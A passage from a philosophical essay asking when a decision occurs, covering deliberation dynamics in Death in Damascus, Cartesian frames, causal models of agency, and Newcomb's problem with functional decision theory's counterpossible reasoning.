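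Changing k matters too. *Deliberation Dynamics* (wo, 2008), an online simulator of the first rule, advises users to increase k if they don't reach an equilibrium. With k = 0.1, the man jumps from 0.9 to 0.11, then back to 0.89, and keeps alternating between roughly those two values. His beliefs about Death and his wish to live are the same in all these versions. If deciding meant reaching equilibrium, he would decide after one round, after infinitely many, or never, depending on the rule.

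Two deliberators can also affect each other's paths. In an example of Pacuit's, Ann and Bob each choose one of two options and get nothing unless their choices match. If both choose the first option, Ann gets 2 and Bob gets 1, and if both choose the second, the payoffs are reversed. Each knows the other's starting credences and rule, so each can work through the other's calculation. Ann begins with a credence of 0.2 for the first option and Bob with 0.4. After one round with k = 10, Ann's credence has risen to 0.213 and Bob's has fallen to 0.379. If one continues the arithmetic, Ann's credence rises for four rounds and then starts to fall, because by then Bob is less than a third likely to choose the first option. Both end up moving towards the second option, although Ann's first four rounds alone would have suggested that she would choose the first.

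An agent's initial confidence about what she will do can also determine what she chooses. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, describes a "nice demon" who rewards an agent for doing what he predicted. If he predicted correctly, she gets 1 for the first act and 2 for the second. Otherwise she gets nothing. If she begins 90% confident that she will do the first act, its expected value is 0.9 and that of the second is 0.2. Deliberating makes her more confident that she will do the first, and she ends up with the smaller prize. If she had begun less than two-thirds confident, she would have ended up with the larger one.

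Schwarz, in *Back to ratificationism?*, lists this dependence among his reservations about the model, which he otherwise likes. Agents who could move directly to the best equilibrium would generally do better than agents who move gradually towards the nearest one. He also asks why finding that an option is better should make an agent only *very slightly* more confident that she will take it. The second doubt seems to me more damaging to the process view. If there is no reason for the steps to be small, the gradual path may be a product of the model that shows little about deciding.

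The small steps look strange when there is no feedback. In the earlier umbrella example, taking the umbrella was worth 8 and leaving it was worth 7. Someone who began at 0.5 and used the first rule with k = 10 would be only 92% confident of taking it after 100 rounds, and would need 980 rounds to reach 99%. She has no need to deliberate this way, because the rain doesn't depend on what she expects to do. Harper makes a similar complaint about a game in which one player's choice is clear after a single round. The other player then has nothing more to learn, but under the Darwin dynamic he moves from 0.5 to 0.995 over eight rounds and still hasn't settled. Harper concludes that the rule needs a shortcut for such cases. With a shortcut, many everyday decisions would end abruptly, as they do on the event view, and deliberation would be gradual only where thinking about the choice keeps changing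 its value.

### What the agent does at equilibrium

Death in Damascus is one of those cases, and the man must still end up in one city or the other. Arntzenius's "No Regrets" (2007) and Joyce's "Regret and Instability in Causal Decision Theory" (2012) both use Skyrms's ideas to defend a form of causal decision theory, but they give different accounts of what happens once further deliberation would change nothing.

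Arntzenius's main example is Johnny, who can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Pressing is worth 10 to him if he isn't a psychopath and −100 if he is, since he would die too. Not pressing is worth 0. Johnny thinks there is only a 1% chance he is a psychopath, so at first the expected value of pressing is 8.9. But he thinks 90% of people who would press such a button are psychopaths. Once he is sure he will press it, the expected value falls to −89, and he regrets his decision before he has acted on it. Arntzenius thinks a rational person should not be able to foresee this kind of regret. Johnny avoids it by ending his deliberation in equilibrium, with a credence of about 0.1 that he will press.

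This is what Arntzenius calls a mixed decision. In game theory, the term usually means that a player lets a chance device choose, with probabilities the player has set. Arntzenius doubts that people have such a device in their heads, and if they did, setting it would be a further act with its own options. He tentatively suggests that making a mixed decision is just ending a rational deliberation with certain credences about what one will do. He admits that this is odd, because decision theory then evaluates what Johnny expects to do rather than the pressing itself.

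Arntzenius also goes further than Skyrms by holding that an ideally rational person would never have the wrong credences. She would be in equilibrium all along and would not need to correct her credences round by round. Arntzenius treats the dynamics only as an aid to seeing that an equilibrium always exists. His account therefore has neither a privileged moment nor a process. The man in Damascus has a credence of 0.5 throughout, and nothing in the theory connects this with his walking out of one city gate or staying at home.

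Joyce keeps the process, and thinks an agent should act on her estimates of what her options are worth only after she has considered all the freely available relevant evidence, including her own leanings. Once the man has done this, his estimates for the two cities are equal, so he may pick either, as a shopper picks one of two identical tins of soup. He will soon wish he had picked the other, but he had no better information when he picked. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that in many of these cases Arntzenius's proposal depends on an incorrect way of calculating expected utilities, and tentatively defends Joyce's proposal.

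Picking lets the man break the tie at the end of his deliberation, but only if he can't predict what he will pick. Suppose he knows that he always breaks ties by staying at home. His credence for Damascus is then 1, not 0.5, so Aleppo looks better and there is no tie to break. Skyrms proves something similar about a "mean demon", who makes an agent lose 50 if she does the first act and he foresaw it, and 100 if she does the second and he foresaw it. If she knows that she will maximise expected utility and how she will break any tie, she can't have consistent probabilities for her acts. If she doesn't know how she will break ties, only one set of probabilities is consistent, two-thirds for the first act and one-third for the second, which gives both acts an expected loss of about 33.

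A predictor who knows more than the agent can leave the agent without an equilibrium. Schwarz, in *Decision problems without equilibria*, treats indecision as a real mental state that causes an act by something like a chance process. If Death can foresee the outcome of that process, the man who is evenly undecided will certainly die, although he can't tell where. His indecision is then worth 0, while each city, taken alone, still looks worth 0.5. So he is no longer in equilibrium, and this version of the case has no other equilibrium.

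Schwarz isn't sure what the man should do. He wants decision theory to provide instructions for building an ideal agent, covering as many cases as possible. Adding a rule that the agent acts once she is certain what she will do would not help a man who never becomes certain. In another version, Death always predicts the outcome of indecision correctly but is only 60% reliable in predicting straight choices. Schwarz is tempted to say that the man should then choose a city and have a 40% chance of survival. If that is right, an agent can sometimes gain a good deal by stopping deliberation and making the kind of choice that the event view describes.

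### Decisions without a headquarters

Skyrms's model still has a single number, p, that an observer could plot against time, but Daniel Dennett's argument applies even to agents without such a number. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), he asks when the British Empire learned that the War of 1812 was over. Diplomats signed a peace treaty in Ghent on 24 December 1814. On 8 January 1815, British and American troops fought the Battle of New Orleans because the news had not reached them. Historians could, in principle, find out when each official and general heard, but none of those days was *the* day the Empire learned of the peace. Even the day the news reached London does not qualify, because soldiers elsewhere were still acting on the Empire's behalf without it.

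Dennett thinks that different parts of the brain detect things and start to control behaviour at different times, fractions of a second apart, and that there is no central place where all their results come together. In *Freedom Evolves* (2003), he argues that if many parts of the brain contribute to a decision at different times, then the decision is spread out too. Someone who looks for the instant at which the self decides has assumed that the self is in one place and receives the results there.

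This shows that a distributed process need not have a moment of decision, but it could still have one. The sorting robot has many parts, but its arm does nothing until "left" appears in the output register, and everything that happens afterwards depends on that entry. In a different robot with no such register, the arm, conveyor belt and parcel scheduler might each read the running score and start preparing for the left bin at 2.4, 2.9 and 3.3 seconds respectively. We could date all three changes exactly and still have no good reason to call one of them the decision. Which robot a person resembles depends on how brains work, and may differ between a reflex-like choice and a career change.

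### What stops the process

One objection to this view is that nobody deliberates forever. The man ends up in one city, so something must have stopped his deliberation, and whatever stopped it was the decision. Skyrms's own work partly supports this objection. Pacuit points out that implementations of Skyrms's model stop at a "satisficing level", where the result is good enough. Skyrms's article on ratifiability also describes a "moment of truth", when the chosen act gets probability 1.

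One reply is that the stopping time can be as arbitrary as the robot's threshold. Suppose the man stops as soon as a round changes his credence by less than 0.01. With k = 10, he stops in the twelfth round, at a credence of 0.61 for Aleppo. If he waits for a change of less than 0.001, he goes on for about forty rounds and stops near 0.52. Either rule ends his deliberation without settling which city he will go to. At 0.61, he expects to go to Aleppo but thinks that Damascus would be better.

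The objector can then say that the decision is whatever takes the man from these credences to a city. For Joyce, that would be the pick. The pick fits Mele's definition rather well, since the man is uncertain what to do and ends his uncertainty by forming an intention. A defender of the process view could accept that the pick happens at a particular time but deny that it should be called the decision, because it is the only step for which the man has no reason. If he had carefully ruled out eight of ten cities, it would be strange to say that he decided only when he in effect tossed a coin between the last two. But this reply applies only to ties, and in most decisions the final step favours one option for a reason.

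In other cases, something outside the agent ends the deliberation. Suppose the last caravan to Aleppo leaves at noon while the man is still going through his rounds of deliberation. He is now staying in Damascus, though nothing in him need have changed at noon. In Skyrms's model an agent always has a "default mixed act", which Harper reads as her best estimate of what she would do if she were forced to choose in her present state. The man's deliberation therefore had some bearing at every round on what he would do, and the caravan's departure only determined which round was the last. If stopping the deliberation were the decision, the caravan driver would have made it. One might object that the man didn't decide and merely ran out of time. That description seems natural if he forgot about the caravan, but less so if he watched it leave.

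Deliberation can also continue after the action has begun. A man on the road to Aleppo can reconsider at every milestone and turn back. As he gets closer, he becomes more confident that he will arrive, and so more confident that Death is waiting there. His deliberation ends at the point of no return, which may depend on the road, his remaining food and when the gates close.

The objection does succeed for one kind of agent. Skyrms contrasts a myopic deliberator, who never thinks about the moment of truth and may fail to reach any decision in a case like this, with one who has foresight. The deliberator with foresight recognises that whichever act she chooses, she will then prefer the other. Since more thinking won't change that, she may as well take the act that currently has the highest expected utility and accept the regrets that will follow. If the man does this when his credence for Aleppo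 is 0.9, he stays in Damascus, the city he had thought himself unlikely to choose. He has a reason for stopping at that point and a reason for the option he takes, and he stops and chooses in a single step. The earlier rounds explain why Damascus looked better to him, but he was still undecided when they ended.

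## The view that the decision point belongs to the model

The man in Damascus had two options because the people who wrote the story gave him two. A complete physical description of him would list where his parts are and how they move, and nothing in it would be labelled an option. If physics involves chance, the description would also include events with several possible results, but such events need not be decisions. A radioactive atom has many possible times of decay, and nobody thinks it decides among them. On the model view, decision points appear only when someone divides a process into an agent that could do various things and an environment in which it does them. The man still ends up in one city, and something in his brain still takes him there, but we can say when he decided only relative to such a division.

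### Cartesian frames

Scott Garrabrant's theory of Cartesian frames, which dates from 2020, gives an exact way to write these divisions down. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, start from a set W of possible worlds. A Cartesian frame over W is a triple

C = (A, E, ·),

where A is the set of acts open to the agent, E is the set of states the environment could be in, and the dot is a function that gives one world, a · e, for each act a and state e. When both sets are finite, the frame is a matrix with a row for every act and a column for every state.

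Suppose the sorting robot gets a parcel whose label is too torn to read. Local parcels belong in the left bin and foreign ones in the right. The robot can also leave the parcel on the belt, which takes it to a person who will sort it correctly but a day late.

| | Parcel is local | Parcel is foreign |
|---|---|---|
| Left bin | on time | misdirected |
| Right bin | misdirected | on time |
| Leave on belt | late | late |

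The matrix shows which facts are up to the robot, though it contains no probabilities and nothing about what the robot wants or will do. The robot can make sure that the parcel is late by leaving it on the belt, and can make sure that it isn't late by using either bin. It can't make sure that the parcel arrives on time, because no row has "on time" in both columns. If the robot could read the label, its options would be the nine policies that assign one of three actions to each of the two kinds of parcel. The policy "left if local, right if foreign" would have "on time" in both columns.

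The number of options also depends on how finely the modeller describes the worlds. Suppose a manager records only whether a parcel went into a bin or stayed on the belt. The rows for left and right then both read "bin, bin", and in the theory, rows with identical entries are the same act. The robot therefore has two options in the manager's frame, and going left instead of right is not a decision. When the score crosses the threshold at 3.1 s, that is just part of how the robot carries out a choice to use a bin.

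Garrabrant and colleagues assume that an agent can freely choose among its acts, and they don't try to explain this freedom. Rohin Shah notes in his Alignment Newsletter summary that one therefore can't apply a frame directly to deterministic physical laws. A frame instead models what agency looks like from the inside. Someone who thinks that decisions are real events in the brain could use the same mathematics, so the theory makes the model view precise enough to test but doesn't establish it.

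### Before and after as two frames

Committing deletes rows. For any subset B of A, Commit^B(C) is the frame with the acts in B, the same environment and the same entries as before. If the robot commits to using a bin, the third row goes. If it then commits to the left bin, one row remains:

| | Parcel is local | Parcel is foreign |
|---|---|---|
| Left bin | on time | misdirected |

Garrabrant and colleagues suggest modelling an agent before and after a commitment in this way, and count the later agent, which has fewer options, as a subagent of the earlier one. "Before" and "after" deciding are then two frames over one set of worlds. Neither frame represents time, so whoever uses them has to choose when to switch from the first to the second. On the model view, a programmer studying the comparison would be right to switch at 3.1 s, when the robot stops reading camera images, and a supervisor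 with a hand on the stop button would be right to switch at 3.5 s, because until then the parcel could still end up somewhere else.

The same pair of frames can represent things that aren't decisions. In an example from *Cartesian Frames*, a driver can take the seaside road, which she values at 1, 5 or 7 depending on whether the weather is rainy, cloudy or sunny, or the highway, which she values at 5 in any weather. Then she discovers a country road, worth 6 in any weather, which adds a row to her matrix. In reverse order, the two matrices represent a driver who knows all three roads and commits not to take the country one. They would be the same if she had forgotten the country road or a landslide had blocked it, so deleting a row represents what a decision removes but doesn't distinguish deciding from losing an option.

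Assuming is the environment's counterpart to committing, and it deletes columns. An operator who knows that all of today's parcels are local can delete the second column, and choosing the left bin then guarantees that a parcel arrives on time.

Externalizing moves part of the agent's choice into the environment. It begins by sorting the acts into groups. Here one group, "use a bin", contains left and right, and the other contains only leaving the parcel on the belt. In the new frame the environment settles which group applies, and the agent settles only which act it would pick from each group. The agent now has two options and the environment has four states, one for each pairing of a group with an old state:

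| | Bin, local | Bin, foreign | Belt, local | Belt, foreign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left if a bin | on time | misdirected | late | late |
| Right if a bin | misdirected | on time | late | late |

This view suits a robot in which one module decides whether to lift a parcel and another picks the bin. For the second module, the first module's choice is a fact about the world, like the parcel's address. Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter gives the example of a sports team. We can treat the whole team as the agent, with the pitch and the opposing team as its environment, or we can treat one player as the agent and count her teammates as part of the environment too.

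Internalizing moves part of the environment into the agent. If we internalize the parcel's address, the agent chooses both the address and the treatment, so it has six options and the environment has one state. The whole depot might be such an agent if it also chooses which parcels to put on the belt. It can guarantee arrival on time by choosing a local parcel and sending it left. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that whenever one agent is a subagent of another, committing and then externalizing turns the larger agent into the smaller one.

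There are therefore two ways to model a robot that has decided to use a bin but not yet which one. Committing deletes the belt row and every world in which the parcel stays on the belt. Externalizing keeps those worlds as the last two columns, where the agent's actions make no difference. Garrabrant prefers externalizing for representing the passage of time. As an agent's earlier moves become part of its environment one by one, it may lose control over some things but never gains any, and it can still take into account every fact it could before, and possibly more. In such a sequence, deciding means that a choice moves from the agent's side of the boundary to the environment's.

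### Agents that last for one action

Frames do not specify how long an act lasts, so a single row of a matrix can stand for a twitch or a five-year plan. Oliver Sourbut, who writes about AI alignment, has suggested treating "actor-moments" as more basic than lasting agents. Each actor-moment gets one opportunity to act and then becomes part of the world's history. In this view, the lasting agent of the textbook loop is a convenient approximation, which works because the agents we usually meet come from processes that favoured durable ones. An actor-moment shapes its successor when the agent updates its memory, rewrites its own code or builds another machine.

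Each actor-moment contains exactly one action, which is the decision, but it is hard to say where one moment ends and the next begins. Sourbut admits that he leaves this open, and suggests only that a moment's length should depend on the form of the algorithm the agent runs. He also sets aside the question of what counts as an act.

These gaps matter a lot for the sorting robot. If a moment is the time it takes to handle one parcel, the robot makes one decision. If a moment is the time it takes to process one camera image, and the camera takes 30 a second, the robot goes through 93 moments before 3.1 s. In nearly all of them, it only passes a slightly different score to the next. Choosing the longer moment leads to something like the event view, and choosing the shorter one leads to something like the process view.

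### Cutting the arrows into the act

In a structural causal model, each variable has an equation that fixes its value from other variables and some random input, and an arrow runs into it from each of those variables. An intervention, written do(Y = y), replaces the equation for Y with the constant y, which cuts every arrow into Y. When a model contains an agent, *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) leaves the agent's decision variables without equations, which a decision-maker is free to supply. The modeller therefore creates a decision point by leaving an equation out. Nothing in the sorting robot corresponds to the missing equation or to the cut, because the camera's signals cause the choice of "left" throughout.

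Their main example is a mouse on ice, with a square to its left and another to its right. It ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If it heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

and if it heads left the chance is 0.3. If the probability that the cheese is on the right drops to 0.1, the two figures swap. A mouse that has had many trials to learn about the change will start heading left. But if the change affects only a single trial, after the mouse has settled on its rule, it will head right as usual and have a 30% chance of getting the cheese. Kenton and colleagues therefore use one node for the mouse's rule and another for what it does on a particular trial, and a modeller can intervene on either.

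Where the cut goes can affect what an agent should do. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take only a closed box, or take both it and an open box containing a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box if it predicted that she would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that she would take both. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) represents her decision rule and her act as separate nodes, and makes the prediction depend on the rule. A cut at the act leaves the prediction unchanged, so taking both boxes gains her an extra thousand dollars, while a cut at the rule allows the prediction to change with it, so taking only the closed box is far better. The first cut places her decision at the moment she reaches for the boxes, and the second places it before the predictor filled them, at least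 if we order events by clock time rather than logical time.

The modeller isn't entirely free to choose where decisions go. Roughly, Kenton and colleagues count a system as an agent if it would change its policy in response to a change in the effects of its actions, and experiments can test for this. A thermostat fails the test because it would go on switching the heater as before even if somebody altered the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with the process that created it passes, because designers who knew about the altered heater would have built a different thermostat. Similarly, a policy from reinforcement learning usually fails once training has ended, while the training process passes.

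By this test the sorting robot isn't an agent either. If the depot swapped the destinations of its two bins, the program would keep sending local parcels left until an engineer rewrote it. The only adaptation happened last year, when the engineers wrote the program, so the test supports a decision node for the rule but not one at 3.1 s. This is awkward for anyone who wants to say when the choice about today's parcel was made, because the engineers had never seen that parcel.

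The test also depends on which variables the modeller includes and on what counts as setting one of them. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) points out that we have to determine which actions correspond to which interventions in the model. For example, an action that intervenes on a medical treatment should presumably change the treatment in the right way and leave other things unchanged. *A phenomenological account for causality in terms of elementary actions* (Janzing and Garrido Mejia, 2024) describes a known circularity. We already need a causal model to tell whether an action affected other variables only through the one it was meant to change. The paper proposes defining causality in terms of elementary actions instead. This may avoid the circularity, but it takes actions for granted, much as Cartesian frames take free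 choice for granted.

### Which frame is best

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that even the question of whether something is an agent needs a frame. The paper starts from a common definition on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to what it receives. It argues that we have to make a choice before we can check any of these conditions. We could say that a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees has that as its goal, unless we have some principle for excluding such goals. Whether a policy that gives a fixed response to each input adapts depends on whether we count any change in its output as adapting or only a change in the policy itself.

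Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame. They mention predictive or explanatory power as one possible standard, following Daniel Dennett's proposal that we treat a system as having beliefs and desires when it is useful to do so. This standard would exclude many frames, such as a deliberately unnatural one in the Alignment Newsletter summary in which the atmosphere "chooses" whether to trap sunlight. That frame would not help anyone predict the weather. But someone who assumes that a chess program will pick a good legal move will predict it far better than most people could from its circuits.

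But a frame's usefulness depends on who is making the prediction. An engineer with a full trace of the sorting program can predict "left" without thinking about options, whereas a customer who knows only the depot's rules can't. If usefulness determined whether the frame fits, the robot would decide relative to the customer but not relative to the engineer, which would be strange. It seems right to say instead that the frame fits the robot in both cases and the engineer just doesn't need it, but then usefulness to a particular person isn't what makes the frame fit.

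Frames can also be judged by their stability over time, which is a less personal standard. A frame that works for every parcel is better than one that somebody has to redraw each morning, and this may help to settle when the decision happens. A better brake would move the point of no return, and a different threshold would change when the score crosses it. After either change, the rest of the robot would still first get the result from the output register, so a boundary drawn there could stay where it is. This is some reason to place the decision at 3.2 s. The reason doesn't apply to the robot without a register, whose arm, belt and scheduler each respond to the running score at a different time.

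The agent's self-model may provide a better reason to prefer one frame. A chess program generates a list of legal moves, scores them and keeps one. The list is in the computer's memory whether or not anyone is watching, and an engineer could log the time at which it shrinks from thirty moves to one. If the best frame for an agent is the one the agent uses, the decision point does belong to a model, but that model is a physical part of the agent and changes at a particular time. This restores much of the event view. But self-models can be wrong. A robot might still be comparing both bins after the belt has carried the parcel past one of them, and an observer who noticed would use a frame with fewer rows. That frame would be a better guide to what the robot can still bring about, although the robot's own frame would better indicate when it stops deliberating.

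*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) rejects the idea that agency depends on a frame, objecting that this would make agency a property of a perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. It instead distinguishes three ordered classes of information processing and reserves agency for systems capable of the highest. A defender of frames can reply that speed also depends on a frame of reference, yet is objective once the frame is fixed. Likewise, given the robot's matrix, it is an objective fact that no row guarantees arrival on time. But the comparison is incomplete, because physics has exact rules for converting speeds between frames of reference, while Abel and colleagues say they haven't yet given a rigorous mathematical definition of their frames. Cartesian frames do come with maps between them, but these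 maps show how two agents' options are related and don't single out either frame as the correct one.

The view also faces a possible regress. If decisions exist only relative to a frame, and somebody has to choose the frame, that choice needs another frame, and so on. It seems there must be a decider before there can be any decisions. The natural reply is that an agent can use a frame without having chosen it. The chess program didn't choose to list the legal moves, and an infant presumably doesn't choose to treat its hand as something it can move. Mele's example of unlocking his office door, where he acquired an intention without deciding on it, shows that people can acquire even quite specific attitudes this way.

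This stops the regress, but it weakens the view. Whether an agent uses a list of options is a fact about how it works, even when nobody is modelling it. Physics has no category of options, but some physical systems represent things as options, so we don't have to choose a frame before asking when one of those systems decided. A thermostat has no such representation, and whether it decides to switch on the heating depends on who is describing it.

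## The view that the decision is the output of a computation

Suppose a camera at the top of the belt sends its frames to the sorting robot and to an office computer. The office computer runs a copy of the sorting program, gets "left", and books a van for the left bin. Half a minute later, the robot processes the same frames and also gets "left". On the event view, these are either two decisions or a forecast followed by a decision. On the output view, there is one decision, the program's output for these frames, which each machine computes once. That output has no date, although each computation of it does, just as there is no day on which 6288 + 1048 became 7336.

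This is an odd way to think about a person's choices, and the main reasons for it come from cases where someone predicts what an agent will do.

### Newcomb's problem

The best-known case is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. As before, the agent can take only the closed box, B, or both B and the open box, A, and the predictor has already filled B if it predicted that she would take only B. Suppose 99% of its past predictions were right.

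| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

One way to choose is to ask how much money she can expect given each choice. If she takes only B, she can expect

0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = $990,000,

and if she takes both, she can expect

0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000.

Evidential decision theory, which scores an act by how good it would be to learn that one had done it, therefore recommends taking only B.

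Causal decision theory treats the contents of B as fixed and recommends taking both boxes. If p is her probability that B is full, taking only B is worth 1,000,000p and taking both is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000, which is greater for any p. People who reason this way usually find B empty. Their standard defence is that the predictor rewards irrationality.

Causal decision theory's recommendation depends on when the agent chooses. If she can bind herself to take only B before the predictor studies her, the theory recommends doing so, because this would cause the predictor to fill the box. Once the predictor has left, it recommends taking both boxes. Some causal decision theorists accept that rational people can be inconsistent over time in this way. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) reject this in *Functional Decision Theory*, and think the correct theory should not advise people to stop using it.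 Under their theory, the agent doesn't need to bind herself, because the recommendation is the same before and after the prediction.

### One function in several places

According to Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent should treat her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function, and ask which output would have the best results. The function takes her beliefs, goals and observations and returns an act. Her brain computes it when she stands in front of the boxes, and the predictor computed something very close to it to predict her choice.

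Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor's model of her to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. The calculators may differ in design and no signal passes between them, but if both work, they give the same answer to the same sum. They say that two systems "subjunctively depend" on a function when both compute it. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colours match too, but if one had been green, the other would still have been pink.

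Their decision rule is

FDT(P, G, x) = arg max E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)], over all actions a.

P stands for the agent's probabilities, G for a graph of what depends on what, x for her observations and V for the value of the outcome. The expression inside do(…) is a variable in the agent's own model that represents the output of the calculation she is carrying out. She can have this variable without knowing its value. Causal decision theory uses the same formula with do(Act = a), which is the cut at the act described earlier. Functional decision theory cuts at the function instead, so the prediction changes too, and the two options score $990,000 and $11,000.

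Evidential decision theory gives these same figures, but the two theories disagree in other cases. In an imaginary world, a lesion makes people enjoy smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Evidential decision theory, in its simplest form, recommends not smoking, because smoking would be evidence that a person has the lesion. Functional decision theory recommends smoking, because the lesion doesn't compute what anybody will decide.

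The theory also treats the case of the man in Damascus differently. Yudkowsky and Soares make Death a perfect predictor and add a cost of $1,000 for fleeing to Aleppo. If surviving is worth $1,000,000, a causal decision theorist who follows Joyce ends up with a credence of 50.05% that he will stay, and may pick either city. A functional decision theorist reasons that Death will be waiting in whichever city his decision function returns. He can't save his life, so he stays and saves the $1,000. The scores of his options don't depend on how confident he is of taking them, so the feedback that drove Skyrms's deliberation dynamics is absent.

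One might object that an agent who follows this theory will be almost certain that she will take only B, and so almost certain that B is full. She could then take both boxes and get the extra $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that she can consider taking both only by imagining that the function returns "both", in which case the predictor would probably have left B empty. They don't claim that her choice sends a signal into the past.

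On this view, it doesn't matter how a machine reaches the answer. A faster program that returned the same bin as the robot's program for every possible stream of frames would compute the same function, even if nothing in it corresponded to the crossing at 3.1 s. But predictors rarely compute exactly the same function as the agent. Chris_Leong (2018), in *One Doubt About Timeless Decision Theories*, points out that it is usually implausible to treat an imperfect predictor as perfect some fixed percentage of the time and guessing otherwise, since its success rate will vary with the algorithm it is trying to predict. A predictor that relies mainly on the agent's age and job may do better than chance without computing anything like her decision. It is then unclear how much of the prediction she should imagine changing.

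### Supposing that a function returns something else

To use the rule, the agent must work out what would happen if the function returned each possible act. But the function returns only one act for a given input. If it returns "only B", then supposing that it returns "both" is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 = 3159. Philosophers call conditionals with impossible suppositions counterpossibles. Yudkowsky and Soares say it is unclear how to define an operation that makes a logical sentence true in the agent's model, so they assume that the graph G already shows how a change in one logical fact would affect everything else. They say that working out how to construct such a graph is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

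*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein) describes two ways to approach the problem. Its main example is a prisoner's dilemma between two identical deterministic programs. Each program scores 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it scores 3 and the other scores 0. A modeller can draw a graph with one node for the algorithm and an arrow from that node to each program's act. Setting the node to "cooperate" gives each program 2, and setting it to "defect" gives each program 1, so cooperating is better.

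To draw this graph, the modeller has to recognise that both machines run the same algorithm, even if one of the programs uses an unfamiliar language or disguised code. The graph is even harder to draw if the opponent copies the agent only 80% of the time. There is also no general rule for which other logical facts should change when one logical fact changes.

The other approach uses proofs instead of a graph. A program goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and searches for a proof that some act would lead to the outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, it finds no proof that either act leads to 3, then proves that cooperating leads to 2, and recommends cooperating. But suppose the program advises an algorithm that always returns Low, where High is worth 3, Med 2 and Low 1. The program can prove that the algorithm doesn't return Med. Anything follows from a contradiction, so it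 can also prove that if the algorithm returns Med, the outcome is 3. Such a conditional is called a spurious counterfactual. If the program checks Med before High, it recommends Med.

Soares and Fallenstein report that this error doesn't occur when the program evaluates its own choice. If the program could prove that it wouldn't take some act, it could also prove that the act led to the best outcome. It would then have to take that act or another one with a proof of the same outcome. However, the procedure depends on whether a proof exists, which no ordinary computer can always determine, and it doesn't work if the outcome depends on chance. They leave open whether a satisfactory general method exists.

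In *On Functional Decision Theory*, which draws on his referee's report on the paper, Schwarz doubts that we have a good model of such suppositions. When mathematicians suppose something false in order to refute it, they accept whatever follows. By that standard, if functional decision theory recommended taking both boxes, B would be empty, and it would also contain a million dollars and a round square. The agent also presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic while making the supposition. But basic arithmetic may entail that the supposition is false, in which case her probabilities would violate the laws of probability.

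Schwarz also points out that we know fairly well how to suppose that a particular event had gone differently, but the output of a function has no place or time. If we suppose that the function returns something else for one problem, we must also decide whether it still returns the same outputs as before for other problems. If it doesn't, the theory will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem. This objection concerns the same feature that lets the view avoid assigning a date to the decision.

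Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians readily reason about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An agent also only needs to answer narrow questions, such as how a predictor's forecast would change. The comparison is imperfect because mathematicians don't yet know whether the conjecture is true, while an agent may be nearly certain what she will do. In a closer example from Soares and Fallenstein, we imagine how internet encryption would fail if there were fast methods for solving a large class of problems that seem hard. This would still make sense after someone proved that no such methods exist. The example suggests that some counterpossibles are meaningful, but it doesn't show how a machine should evaluate them.

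Schwarz suggests replacing the impossible supposition with the question "What if I were the kind of agent who takes only B?", since such agents are possible. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar proposal, in which the agent imagines running a different function. They object that she would also have to imagine every predictor of her actual function behaving as if that function had changed, which brings the impossible supposition back. The objection seems hasty when the predictor examined her, since it would have examined a different agent if she had been different. It is more convincing for a twin in another room, who would still run the old function if she alone had been different.

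### Whether the past is still up for choice

Even with a perfect account of counterpossibles, one could doubt that they should guide action. Schwarz imagines someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is very good at predicting who will pay, but not infallible. Functional decision theory recommends refusing, because people who refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz thinks refusing would be insane, because not being blackmailed is no longer an option. He admits that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

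Yudkowsky and Soares reply that agents who follow their theory end up better off. Whether they do depends on the period considered. Among people who have already received the threat, those who pay do better, but over a lifetime those who would refuse may do better because they receive fewer threats. Schwarz adds that functional decision theory can leave its followers worse off even over a lifetime. In his example, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, and believes that his father faced the same choice and used functional decision theory. If the theory recommended not having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist in misery than not at all. The theory therefore recommends that he have children. A causal decision theorist in his position would not have children and would live a happier life.

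Yudkowsky and Soares claim superiority only for "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the dilemma at hand, and they admit that they have no precise definition of fairness. They might exclude this case because the man's existence depends on what his father did. But an agent's reward in the prisoner's dilemma also depends on what her twin does, so it is hard to exclude this case without also excluding the prisoner's dilemma.

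*Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* is sympathetic to refusing the blackmailer but argues that the theory's success doesn't justify it. That success is a reason, before any threat arrives, to become someone who refuses, but it is not clearly a reason for someone who has never considered the question to refuse now. The post describes three beliefs that would give that person a reason: that there might be other branches of reality where the choice prevents the blackmail, that refusing might make the present reality impossible, or that the agent might *be* the abstract computation that determines whether the blackmail happens. Yudkowsky and Soares say they are agnostic about the metaphysical status of computations.

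That agnosticism doesn't affect the formula, but it leaves unclear when the agent decides. If she is her body, she computes the function today, and the predictor computed it yesterday. If she is the computation, both events are equally hers, and the contents of the box weren't fixed before she began to choose. I find the second idea hard to accept for a person who can see and touch the boxes.

### Logical time

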